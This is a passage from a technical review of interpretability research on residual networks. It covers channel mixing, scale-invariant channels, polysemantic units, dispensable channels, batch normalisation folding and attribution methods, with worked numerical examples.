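Still, the list of channels changes between runs. In block 2.0, only channels 3, 7, 15 and 53 passed both versions in 2024. The supplement to Longon's 2025 study lists only channels 50 and 53 for that block. Channels 3, 7 and 15 should have passed again, since the 2025 criteria are the 2024 ones with the third removed. Longon acknowledges that results may vary because feature visualisation involves randomness. The counts are therefore rough estimates, especially for small groups of channels.

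### Ablating the scale-invariant channels

Longon (2025) tested whether the network uses these channels to recognise objects at different sizes, which responses to selected images don't show. Longon ablated all 23 passing channels in block 2.1 and, separately, all 46 in block 3.1, replacing each channel's value at every position of the block output with its centre neuron's average activation over the ImageNet validation set. The network then classified the validation photographs at their normal size and at five enlarged sizes. Longon enlarged each photograph by cropping it to its centre, which removed between 10% and 50% of its width and height, and stretching what remained.

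For comparison, Longon ablated equally large random sets of channels that had failed the criteria, using ten sets per block. Because random channels might be less useful for recognition in general, in block 2.1 Longon used only sets whose ablation reduced accuracy on normal photographs by more than ablating the scale-invariant channels did. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so there Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than ablating the scale-invariant channels did. Their rarity suggests that the scale-invariant channels in block 3.1 matter more than average even for recognizing normal photographs.

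The outcome measure was accuracy without the scale-invariant channels divided by accuracy without the random ones. If the scale-invariant channels help specifically with changes in size, this ratio should be lower for enlarged photographs than for normal ones. It was lower at all five enlarged sizes in both blocks. The effect was small, and Longon describes the findings as tentative.

The screening could have produced part of the effect. It selected random sets that did unusual damage on normal photographs, and some of that damage will have been specific to the normal size. These sets would tend to do less damage on enlarged photographs, so the ratio would fall even if the scale-invariant channels played no role in handling size. Comparing against unscreened random sets would show how large this bias is.

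The ablation also tests the channels rather than the addition, because replacing the block output removes the small and large versions of the features together. A more direct experiment would separately replace the skip path's and the branch's contributions to these channels. If Longon's account is right, replacing the skip path's contribution should mostly harm recognition of the small versions, and replacing the branch's should mostly harm recognition of the large ones.

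### Limits of the method

Both studies depend heavily on feature visualisation, and the settings varied across the network. The usual procedure shifts the image by random amounts during optimisation, known as jitter, which makes the result easier for people to interpret. Large shifts made the procedure unreliable at activating a centre neuron, so Longon used no jitter in blocks 1.1 and 2.0, a little in the branch of 2.1 and in all of 3.0, and the usual amount in later blocks. Because the input of block 2.1 is the output of 2.0, the input's preferred images were made without jitter, while those of the branch they are compared with were made with a little. The input and branch of block 3.1 also had different settings. Some of the differences in mix ratio may come from these settings.

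All neurons in a channel share one filter, so the centre neuron detects the same thing as the others, apart from effects near the image's edge. Using centre neurons is more of a problem in the ablation, because photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so the average activation there may be unusual at other positions.

All these results come from one trained network, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Longon suggests looking for the same patterns in other ResNets, and training matched networks with and without skip connections to measure how much the connections contribute to robustness to size. No such replication or experiment seems to have been published yet.

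*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026), the closest recent work, compared whole layers' activations for an image and for a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy, and scored how well the spatial pattern stayed aligned, with 1 meaning unchanged. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, this invariance score rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the deepest one, whereas Longon's candidates are most common in the middle of the network and absent at the end. Both results can be right, because later layers can inherit invariance that earlier blocks created. But the score covers all three kinds of change together, with rescaling of at most 10%, so it can't confirm or refute Longon's account.

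Designers can also build scale invariance into a network. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) describes networks whose responses change predictably when the image changes size, and proves that skip connections preserve this behavior. A separate step that selects across sizes then makes the network scale invariant. An ordinary ResNet has no such guarantee, so any block that is scale invariant must have learned to be.

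### Earlier visualisation studies

The idea that a channel keeps some of its identity from block to block predates the mix ratio. Besides the tandem-bicycle channel, Chu and colleagues displayed four randomly chosen channels from the first stage of ResNet-50. Channel 79 barely changed, channel 150 went from slightly curved lines to loops and tighter curves, and channel 210 showed no recognisable feature after the first block but responded to parallel lines after the second. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, compared ResNet-34 with the same network without skip connections. In ResNet-34, a channel had similar preferred images in different layers. They also found 13 channels that were zero for every validation image after the first pooling step, compared with two in the plain network. When they added noise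 to all these silent channels, the ResNet's classification loss rose by 1.27, while the plain network's hardly changed. They speculated that the ResNet leaves some channels empty early on because later layers use them for different features. The noise experiment fits this, since a skip connection would carry the noise into channels that later blocks need, but it doesn't show that training reserved the channels for that purpose.

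### Networks that learn how to combine layers

An ordinary residual network adds the skip path and the branch with a fixed weight of 1 each, so researchers have to infer the balance between them from activations. Some designs, such as highway networks, compute the balance explicitly. Each channel in a highway network has a gate g between 0 and 1, and the output is (1 − g) times the input plus g times the branch output. A gate near 0 keeps the channel and a gate near 1 overwrites it, so researchers can read Longon's spectrum directly from the gates.

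The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) goes further, for language models. It replaces the running sum with a weighted average, so that each attention operation or feed-forward network can draw on any earlier layer's output:

h = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

Here h is the input to the layer, v₀ is the embedding (the word's initial vector), and v₁ to vₙ are the outputs of the earlier layers. The weights α are positive and add up to 1. To compute them, the layer rescales each earlier output to a common size, takes its dot product with a learned vector, and applies a softmax to the results, so the weights depend on the text. A version that uses fewer resources sums the outputs within groups of consecutive layers and weights the group totals instead. The Kimi Team used this version in a model with 48 billion parameters and estimated that it matches the loss of a standard design trained with 1.25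 times as much computation.

In a smaller model with 16 attention and 16 feed-forward layers, each layer on average put the most weight on the output immediately before it, but some also drew on much earlier outputs. The embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout the network, especially in the inputs to attention. Feed-forward layers relied more on recent outputs.

In a further experiment, the Kimi Team used a separate mixture of sources for each of 16 groups of channels. The loss rose slightly, from 1.746 to 1.752, and they concluded that the best mixture is largely the same for all channels. This is compatible with Longon's finding of kept, mixed and overwritten channels side by side in one block, because α only scales a layer's whole output. The layer can still write strongly to some channels and weakly to others through its own last weights, an effect that Longon's ratio includes but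 α does not.

Later work suggests that the mixture need not be uniform. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a 10-billion-parameter model with four parallel streams, each with its own weights. In the inputs to feed-forward networks, two of the streams gave the embedding prominent weight and the other two gave it little. Other large models also use the design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the grouped version and adds a learned scale to the step that equalises the sizes of earlier outputs. This scale can let size differences influence the weights again.

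A researcher can read from these weights where each layer gets its input, which makes them appealing as explanations. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether a large weight means a large effect. The experiment used a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with the grouped version, and 200 artificial prompts that each listed a few names with associated words and asked for one of the words. Javadov set the weight of one kind of source to zero, scaled up the others so they still added up to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

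| Source removed | Average weight in attention inputs | Fall | Average weight in feed-forward inputs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older groups | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Most recent complete group | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current group | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward inputs, the current group had the largest weight, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current group. Almost all of the damage from removing the embedding came from the first third of the layers. This mismatch has two plausible explanations. The weights multiply vectors that can differ greatly in length, so a source with a smaller weight can still contribute more if its vector is long enough. Also, the embedding and the current group are the only two sources in the first layers, so removing one leaves only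 the other.

Javadov also loaded a model trained with ordinary skip connections into the same software, which assigned it weights by a fixed formula. The current group received 84% of the weight on average, exactly as the formula predicts, so these weights contained no information about what the model had learned. Weights from a model trained with the mechanism might help explain that model, but the evidence on what they mean comes from one such model and one artificial task, where the model answered 54% of the four-choice questions correctly. Javadov's intervention strengthens the remaining sources, so it measures how much the model relies on a path. A source with no measurable effect may still carry information that the model can also get elsewhere.

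## Convolutions inside the branch

Longon's mix ratio treats the branch as a single unit with a single output, but the branch also contains channels that never leave the block. In a first-stage bottleneck of ResNet-50, these are the 64 channels between the two 1×1 convolutions, a quarter of the 256 in the block's output. Using fewer channels here saves computation, since a 3×3 convolution with 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights, while one with 256 in and out would have 589,824.

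The narrow stage also limits what the branch can add. At each position, the 256 branch outputs are different weighted sums of the same 64 numbers, apart from constants added by the normalisation, so 64 suitably chosen outputs are usually enough to calculate the other 192. This limit isn't visible in the block output, because the skip path contributes 256 numbers of its own.

A single inner channel can feed all 256 outputs, with positive weights for some and negative weights for others, so removing it can change every channel of the block output a little. In ResNet-18 the last convolution is 3×3, so each output combines 64 inner channels across nine positions. An output can, for example, detect a curve by combining short edges that different inner channels detect at neighbouring positions.

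### Two inner channels in one output channel

Suppose one inner channel responds to wheels and another to dogs' faces. The last convolution adds the two in output channel 1 and subtracts the face channel from the wheel channel in output channel 2.

| Image | Wheel channel | Dog-face channel | Output 1 (weights 1 and 1) | Output 2 (weights 1 and −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
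| Dog's face | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Output 1 responds to both wheels and dogs' faces, although each inner channel responds to only one of them. Researchers call a channel like output 1 polysemantic. Output 2 is zero when both objects are present, as it would be for an empty image, even though both inner channels are active.

The branch output still contains the two inner features, but as combinations of its channels. Half the sum of the two outputs gives the wheel channel, and half their difference gives the dog-face channel. For the image with both objects, these are (6 + 0)/2 = 3 and (6 − 0)/2 = 3. This calculation can fail at the block output because, if the skip path contributes nothing, the final ReLU turns the −3 for the dog's face into 0, and the result is 1.5 for each feature.

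Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, tried to separate the meanings of polysemantic channels by tracing where each response comes from. For a given image, they scored each channel i of a lower layer by its contribution to the channel k they wanted to explain:

contribution of i = activation of i × gradient of k with respect to i

The gradient measures how much k would change if i changed slightly. In the example, output 1 has the value 3 for both the wheel and the dog's face, but the contributions are (3, 0) for the wheel and (0, 3) for the dog. Dreyer and colleagues calculated these lists of contributions for the 100 images that activated a channel most strongly, then grouped images with similar lists using a clustering algorithm. Each group defines a "virtual" channel, and a new image belongs to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

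They applied this to the penultimate layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. One ResNet-50 channel responded to both printed letters and orcas, and the method separated the two. Such channels were a minority. The researchers split each channel's top images into two groups by appearance, and for a few hundred of the 2,048 channels, the groups were much more uniform than the whole set.

Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the groups by using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to measure how similar the images were. Grouping by contributions separated the images better than grouping by the activations of the penultimate layer itself, in all three networks and for any number of groups from two to five. One reason is that activations reflect everything in a photograph. For example, a boat or an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture changes the activations of other channels but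 contributes little to a channel that detects vegetation on the horizon.

CLIP groups images imperfectly, as the researchers acknowledge. One channel seemed to detect triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the blades of toy windmills. CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, although the channel was probably detecting the same shape in both. The researchers also did not remove the supposed sources to check that the matching response disappeared.

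It is also unclear how much of this work concerns the inside of the block. The 2,048 channels match the width of the last block's output, while the inner layers there have only 512. The contributions come from the "next lower-level layer", which could be the last inner layer or the output of the previous block. If it is the inner layer, the groups identify inner channels that drive different responses. If it is the previous block's output, each score combines what arrived through the skip path and the branch.

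### Single channels or combinations of channels

Hardly any published work applies the same test to inner convolutions and to block outputs. Godfrey and colleagues did so with network dissection, which compares channels with a library of images in which people have labelled colours, textures, objects and scenes pixel by pixel. For each channel, the method marks the positions with the top 0.5% of all its activations and enlarges the resulting mask to the size of the image. It then divides the area where the mask and a labelled concept overlap by the total area they cover together. A channel counts as interpretable if this fraction is above 0.04 for at least one concept. This threshold is lenient, since a mask as large as the labelled region passes if about 8% of it overlaps.

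Godfrey and colleagues then rotated the activations. A rotation replaces each channel with a weighted mixture of all the channels but preserves the distances between activation vectors, so no information is lost. They increased the rotation gradually, from none to a full random rotation, and counted the interpretable units at each step. If single channels are more interpretable than mixtures of channels, the count should fall as the rotation increases.

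The study compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained without the ReLU after the addition, and with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks this ReLU.

| Network | Measurement point | Interpretable units as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | block output | fewer |
| ResNet-50 without the final ReLU | block output | about the same |
| ConvNeXt | block output | more |
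| ResNet-50 without the final ReLU | a convolution inside the block | more |

The two networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50, regardless of rotation. An appendix describes the rise inside the block as a general tendency, which apparently holds in the ordinary ResNet-50 too.

The results at the block output fit the theory behind the experiment. ReLU works on each channel separately, so a rotation before it can't usually be undone after it. During training, this favours putting useful features in single channels. Without the ReLU, the next layer could use a rotated version just as well, so a channel is only one direction among many. Single channels are therefore a reasonable unit of analysis at the block outputs of an ordinary ResNet-50, but this test gives no reason to prefer them to random mixtures without the final ReLU. The conclusion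 does not carry over directly to pre-activation ResNets, where nothing follows the addition but each branch begins by normalising the stream's channels and applying ReLU to each one separately.

The result inside the block is harder to explain, because the theory doesn't predict that rotation would increase the number of interpretable units at any of the three inner convolutions. Godfrey and colleagues don't specify which one they measured. The first two feed a ReLU directly, so the theory would predict fewer interpretable units. The last one has no ReLU of its own, and in the modified network none follows the addition either, so the count should stay about the same.

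One possible explanation is that inner channels detect things the library has no labels for. A channel could then be a natural unit of the network's computation and still fail the dissection test. Another experiment by Godfrey and colleagues gives some support for separating the question of whether a channel is a natural unit from whether it matches a label. They took a small image classifier without skip connections, transformed the channels just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling of channels than after a random rotation. The later layers evidently depended on the individual channels, whether or not those channels matched concepts people have names for.

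So the dissection results are a reason to examine combinations of inner channels while continuing to study single ones. It would help to repeat the test on each of the three convolutions, before and after its ReLU.

### Interpretability by type of layer

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) broke their results down by layer type but did not include block outputs as a type. They automated a test that earlier researchers had given to people. A participant sees nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then decides which of two further images activates it more. In the automated version, an image-similarity model makes the choice. A channel's score is the average probability of the right answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfectly predictable channel approaches 1. The scores correlated at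 0.80 with those of human participants, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data.

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Linear layers had the highest average scores, followed by convolutions, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences were small but statistically significant because there were so many units.

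This ranking can't be used to compare points within a residual block. After training, the batch normalisation that follows each convolution only multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another. Ordering images by how strongly they activate the channel therefore gives the same order before and after normalisation, or the reverse order if the multiplier is negative. Since the test depends only on which images activate a channel most and least, a channel should get essentially the same score at both points. The average gap between the two layer types therefore probably comes from differences between the networks and layers in the sample. Zimmermann and colleagues also followed every convolution and normalisation layer of a ResNet-50 through training and saw no general difference between the two types in how the scores changed.

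They found a clearer relationship with width. Wider convolutional and linear layers had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.94, but the researchers calculated it from only five averages and warned that depth could be a confounder. In a bottleneck, the last 1×1 convolution has four times as many channels as the 3×3 convolution before it. If the relationship holds within blocks, the last convolution's channels should be easier to interpret than those of the 3×3 convolution. That would be surprising given the wheel and dog example, in which the last convolution creates the polysemantic channel. The published comparison pools layers from hundreds of networks, so it doesn't show whether the relationship holds within a block.

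Sparsity, meaning that a channel is active for only a few images, is not a good substitute for such a test. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used human ratings and found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people could interpret it. Finding sparser activations inside a block than at its output therefore doesn't show that the inner channels are easier to understand.

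### Active channels without a separate role

An inner channel can also be active, and even recognisable, but add nothing to what the rest of the layer provides. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, studied this by training ResNet-18s on ImageNet with a quarter to four times the standard number of channels. They distinguished two kinds of dispensable units. Removing a prunable unit doesn't change the network's answers much. Redundant units have activations that a weighted sum of other units in the same layer can reproduce.

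To estimate the number of prunable units, Casper and colleagues removed units at random until 20% of the network's answers changed. They also calculated how many combinations of channels were needed to account for 95% of the variation in a layer, and counted any channels beyond that number as redundant. When they doubled the width of a ResNet-18, the number of prunable units far more than doubled, while the number of redundant units grew at about the same rate as the network. Both kinds appeared in individual layers, with no consistent relationship to depth.

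A redundant channel is not always prunable. Suppose two inner channels always have the same activation u, and the next layer gives them weights of 50.5 and −49.5. Together they contribute 50.5u − 49.5u = u. Each is redundant because the other is an exact copy, but removing the first changes the total from u to −49.5u. Conversely, a channel that resembles no other is prunable if the next layer gives it a weight of zero. A similarity measure would correctly classify the first two channels' activations as duplicates and the last channel's as unique, but it would be misleading about the effect of removing them.

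The study is good evidence that a wide ResNet-18 has many units whose removal makes little difference. It is weaker evidence about whole channels, because Casper and colleagues treated each position in a channel as a separate unit in the removal experiments, and a channel that has lost some positions can still pass on much of its information. Casper and colleagues also did not separate layers inside residual blocks from block outputs, so it remains unknown whether dispensable units are more common inside the blocks or at their outputs.

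One study examined whether wide networks are harder to interpret. It compared feature visualisations for eight units from the narrowest ResNet-18 and eight from the widest at the end of each of the four stages. The comparison measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, on the assumption that smoother images are easier to interpret. The narrow network's images were significantly smoother only in the last stage, by about 12%. This is at most a hint that wide networks are harder to interpret, because the study used only eight units per network at each stage and smoothness is an indirect measure of interpretability.

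The pair of copies also shows why removing channels one at a time can be misleading. Removing one copy changes the output by about 50u, while removing both changes it by only u. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses this problem in the search for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that account for a particular behaviour. Many search methods remove components one after another and keep only those whose removal changes the result. The paper gives the example of a small logical network that outputs its second input, x₂. One component computes x₂, two others both compute x₁, and the network combines their outputs with an operation under which two equal values cancel. In the circuit made of these three, removing any single component gives wrong answers, so all three appear necessary, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a circuit that is always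 right.

Hadad and colleagues therefore define several degrees of minimality. A locally minimal circuit fails if any one component is removed, whereas a subset-minimal circuit fails if any group of components is removed. They also replace the usual check on a sample of images with a mathematical proof. One type of proof covers every image within a set distance of the chosen examples. Another shows that the circuit still matches the full network when researchers replace the values of the omitted components with any values those components could take over a range of inputs. In their experiments on image networks, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input, while circuits from their method were guaranteed to match it over the whole range.

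The method lets the user decide whether a component is a neuron, a convolution filter or something larger. This choice determines what the guarantee covers in a residual network. If the components are whole blocks, a proof that a block belongs to the smallest possible circuit doesn't show which of the block's inner channels the circuit needs, or whether some of them cancel each other out.

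## Normalisation layers

ResNet-18 has 20 convolutions, each followed by a batch normalisation layer. It isn't obvious that the normalisation layers belong on a list of the network's components, because in a trained network they only multiply each channel by one constant and add another.

For a single channel, batch normalisation computes

y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the convolution's output at one position, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, γ is the learned scale, β is the learned shift, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. After training, the layer uses a fixed mean and variance computed from the whole dataset or a large sample of it (*PruneNet*, 2020).

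Suppose a channel has a mean of 2, a variance of 4, a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.1. Ignoring ε, the formula becomes

y = 0.5 × (x − 2)/2 + 0.1 = 0.25x − 0.4

Since x is a weighted sum, an engineer can multiply the filter's weights by 0.25, add −0.4 to the result and delete the normalisation layer. This is called folding, and it doesn't change the network's outputs.

### Raw filter size

Multiplying the filter's weights by 10 makes every x ten times as large, so the mean rises from 2 to 20 and the variance from 4 to 400. The normalised output is then 0.5 × (10x − 20)/20 + 0.1, which is still 0.25x − 0.4. The output stays the same only if the mean and variance are measured again, as happens automatically in training. If someone rescales the filter of a finished network without updating the stored mean and variance, the output becomes 2.5x − 0.4.

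In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) criticised methods that shrink networks by deleting filters with small weights. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the filter before it, so in principle that filter's weights could be close to zero without any loss of accuracy. Raw filter size is therefore a poor guide to which channels matter. It is better to compare filters after folding the normalisation into them, because a filter and a copy ten times as large fold into the same weights.

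### Does a layer that folds away have behaviour of its own?

One argument for interpreting a convolution and its normalisation layer together is that folding the two into a single layer doesn't change the function the network computes, so no experiment on the outputs can distinguish the folded network from the original. On this view, it doesn't matter how a multiplier such as 0.25 is divided between the filter, variance and scale.

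γ controls an entire channel with one number, and Ye and colleagues compare it to a gate or a dam. When γ = 0, the channel outputs β for every image. Panigrahi, Chen and Kuo (2018) note in *Analysis on Gradient Propagation in Batch Normalized Residual Networks* that a normalised channel has mean β and variance γ². Setting γ to 0 therefore replaces the channel with its own average, a standard form of ablation that normalisation layers make easy to perform.

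Training also depends on these layers. While the network is learning, μ and σ² change with every batch, so normalisation isn't a fixed linear map, and folding it into the adjacent weights would change how the network learns. Panigrahi and colleagues showed mathematically that normalisation and the residual design together keep the variance of the gradients, the signals that update the weights, within a limited range from block to block.

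The first argument seems right for a trained ResNet, because folding the normalisation layers doesn't change what the network computes. But it doesn't explain the sizes of the branches, which depend on how the network was trained.

### Why the branch starts out small

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculated how large the two paths are before training begins. They used a simplified block whose branch consists of normalisation, ReLU and one layer of random weights:

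1. The weights have a mean of zero, so the branch output is uncorrelated with the block's input, and the variances of the two paths add up.
2. The standard starting weights are just large enough to make up for what ReLU removes. The branch output therefore has the same variance as the signal that enters the ReLU.
3. Without normalisation, that signal is the block's input. Each block adds as much variance as it receives, so the variance doubles every time.
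4. With normalisation, the signal entering the ReLU has a variance of about 1. Each block adds 1, so the input to block ℓ has a variance of about ℓ.
5. The branch therefore supplies 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance in the output of block ℓ.

| Block | Input variance without normalisation | Input variance with normalisation | Branch's share of output variance with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
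| 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 512 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 100 | 1% |

Normalisation divides the activations by √ℓ to bring their variance from ℓ down to 1. A typical block's position ℓ is proportional to the total number of blocks, so normalisation shrinks the branch by roughly the square root of the network's depth. Most blocks in a deep network therefore initially output near-copies of their input. De and Smith measured the variances in an untrained convolutional ResNet on CIFAR-10 images and found that they grew linearly with depth, as predicted, with a slope slightly below 1.

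They then tested whether the small branch makes deep networks trainable. They replaced normalisation with a learnable number α that multiplies each branch output, a method they call SkipInit. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| SkipInit, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
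| SkipInit, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, block output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

In the last row, dividing by √2 stops the variance from doubling, but the branch still contributes half the variance. The thousand-layer network still failed, so preventing the variance from exploding isn't enough, and the size of the branch relative to the skip path must also matter.

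The calculation covers only the untrained network, and training can change every scale. It may still help explain why deleting one block from a deep network often does little damage. The calculation needs adjusting for the original ResNet, where downsampling blocks also normalise the projected input. Both paths then start with a variance of about 1, so the branch's share returns to a half at the start of each new stage. This could partly explain Longon's finding that downsampling blocks mostly overwrite their input, although nobody seems to have tested the connection.

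### Training only the scales and shifts

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the normalisation parameters γ and β, leaving every convolution and the final layer at their random starting values. In a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, γ and β make up 8,300 of 1.7 million parameters. The network reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 93.3% when everything was trainable and 10% for guessing. An 866-layer version trained with the same restriction reached 82%.

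To test whether any small set of trainable numbers would do as well as γ and β, Frankle and colleagues instead trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 percentage points lower. They needed to train between 8 and 16 such weights per channel to match the accuracy they got with γ and β.

The network achieved its accuracy partly by switching channels off. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the scales ended up between −0.01 and 0.01, and setting these to zero didn't reduce accuracy. This is good evidence that the scale can act as a gate, but weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary networks, because the experiment left the network few other ways to learn. When all parameters were trainable, only about 4% of the scales were that close to zero.

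In ordinary training, the learned scales (γ) mostly shrink without reaching zero. The proportion with magnitude below 0.05 rose from 3% in a 14-layer network to 48% in an 866-layer one. He et al. had earlier found that layers in deeper ResNets have smaller responses, but they measured these directly after normalisation, where a channel's standard deviation equals the magnitude of γ, so they were largely measuring the learned scales.

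### Small scales and important channels

A small γ doesn't by itself show that a channel is unimportant, because larger weights in the next convolution can make up for a smaller scale and shift, as in the earlier example of a rescaled inner channel.

Ye and colleagues knew of this exchange but still used γ to decide which channels to remove. They argued that channels are comparable because γ always multiplies values of a standard size, and that rescaling has no effect across layers if the next convolution also has batch normalisation. The second argument holds for a factor common to all the channels in a layer, which the next normalisation cancels, but it doesn't rule out an exchange between a single channel's scale and the next convolution's weights for that channel. Their method also adds a penalty on γ during training, so a channel keeps a large scale only if the resulting reduction in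 the network's error outweighs the penalty. In a network trained without that penalty, a small scale is weaker evidence that a channel is unimportant.

Frankle and colleagues' experiment gives a partial answer to how often training produces large weights that compensate for small scales. Setting scales below 0.01 to zero didn't reduce accuracy. It would have done so if large weights had been compensating for them. With a threshold of 0.05, accuracy stayed close to normal in most networks but fell in the deepest and widest ones. Very small scales therefore seem to mark dispensable channels, but moderately small ones can't be assumed to in very large networks.

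A large scale can be misleading too. With γ = 1 and β = −3, a channel with normally distributed values is above zero at only about one position in 740, and ReLU sets the rest to zero. *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks* (2020) proposes deleting such channels, which a method based on γ alone would keep. However, a channel that almost always outputs zero might be detecting something rare.

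How easily γ can be interpreted also depends on where the normalisation layer sits in the block. In a ResNet-18 block, the first normalisation acts on inner channels, whose scale the next convolution can offset. The second acts on the branch output, and its γ is the standard deviation of what the branch adds to a channel. The next block can't offset this γ, because the weights that read the branch's contribution also read the skip path's. The second γ is therefore easier to interpret, and Longon found that it is smaller in channels that a block mostly keeps. Even there, γ = 0 silences only the branch, and as Frankle and colleagues point out, the skip path can still make the channel active.

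### Heat maps before and after folding

Folding preserves a network's outputs but can change the explanations that some methods give for them. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer until every pixel has a share. One common rule, the z⁺-rule, assigns relevance only to inputs with a positive contribution. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that rules of this kind can distribute relevance differently in networks that compute the same function. For example, a researcher can treat batch normalisation as a separate 1×1 convolution or merge it with a neighbouring layer.

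Suppose the channel from the first example has a scale of −0.5 instead of 0.5, so that y = −0.25x + 0.6. Input A contributes 2 to the convolution and input B contributes −6, so x = −4 and y = 1.6.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the convolution | 2 | −6 |
| Credit with normalisation as a separate layer | all | none |
| Contribution to the folded layer | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Credit after folding | none | all |

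When normalisation is treated as a separate layer, its single input x makes a positive contribution of −0.25 × −4 = 1, so the credit passes back to the convolution. Only A's contribution is positive there, so A receives the credit. Folding normalisation into the convolution reverses both signs and gives the credit to B. An intervention supports the folded version, since removing B would reduce y from 1.6 to 0.1, while removing A would increase it to 2.1.

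Complete reversals like this require a negative scale, and only about 5% of the scales were negative in Frankle and colleagues' normally trained 110-layer network. With a positive scale, A and B keep their relative shares, but the total they receive can change if the rule also assigns credit to constants. In the first example, folding changes the constant from +0.1 to −0.4. Folding should hardly affect the ε-rule. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), in ReLU networks this rule closely resembles multiplying each input by its gradient, and folding doesn't change the gradients.

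*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes folding before calculating relevance. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes the general procedure, canonisation, which replaces a network with an equivalent one that lacks the troublesome components. This is straightforward in an ordinary ResNet, where normalisation directly follows a convolution. DenseNets place normalisation and a ReLU before the convolution, so the procedure first has to swap the normalisation with the ReLU and adjust the ReLU's threshold. The first normalisation in a pre-activation ResNet's branch has the same problem. Two studies that apply the same rule to the same ResNet can produce different heat maps if they handle normalisation differently, so a study needs to state how it handled normalisation for others to compare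 the results.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which has a similar formula but behaves differently. It takes the vector of activations at one position in the text and computes, for each element i,

yᵢ = γᵢ × (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that vector's own elements, both in training and in use. A widespread variant, RMSNorm, leaves out the mean and the shift. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can fold the centring, scale and shift into neighbouring layers. The division by σ must stay because σ is different for every input.

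This division lets one part of the vector affect all the others. Suppose the stream has four dimensions and there are two possible next words, A and B. The final matrix scores A as twice the first normalised element and B as twice the second, and gives the other two elements zero weight. A neuron then adds (0, 0, 6, −6) to the stream.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 7, −7) |
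| Standard deviation | 1 | 5 |
| Scores of A and B | 2 and −2 | 0.4 and −0.4 |
| Probability of A | 98% | 69% |

The neuron writes only to dimensions that don't affect the final matrix's output, yet it makes the model much less confident. Direct logit attribution, which Janiak and colleagues criticised for not accounting for later erasure, would attribute none of this effect to the neuron. The method holds σ at its recorded value and measures only what the neuron writes towards each word.

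### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found neurons that work this way in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). They looked for neurons with large output weights but little effect on the relative scores of words. Training normally penalises large weights, so such neurons had to be useful for something. The neurons wrote almost exclusively to about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream that the unembedding matrix almost ignores.

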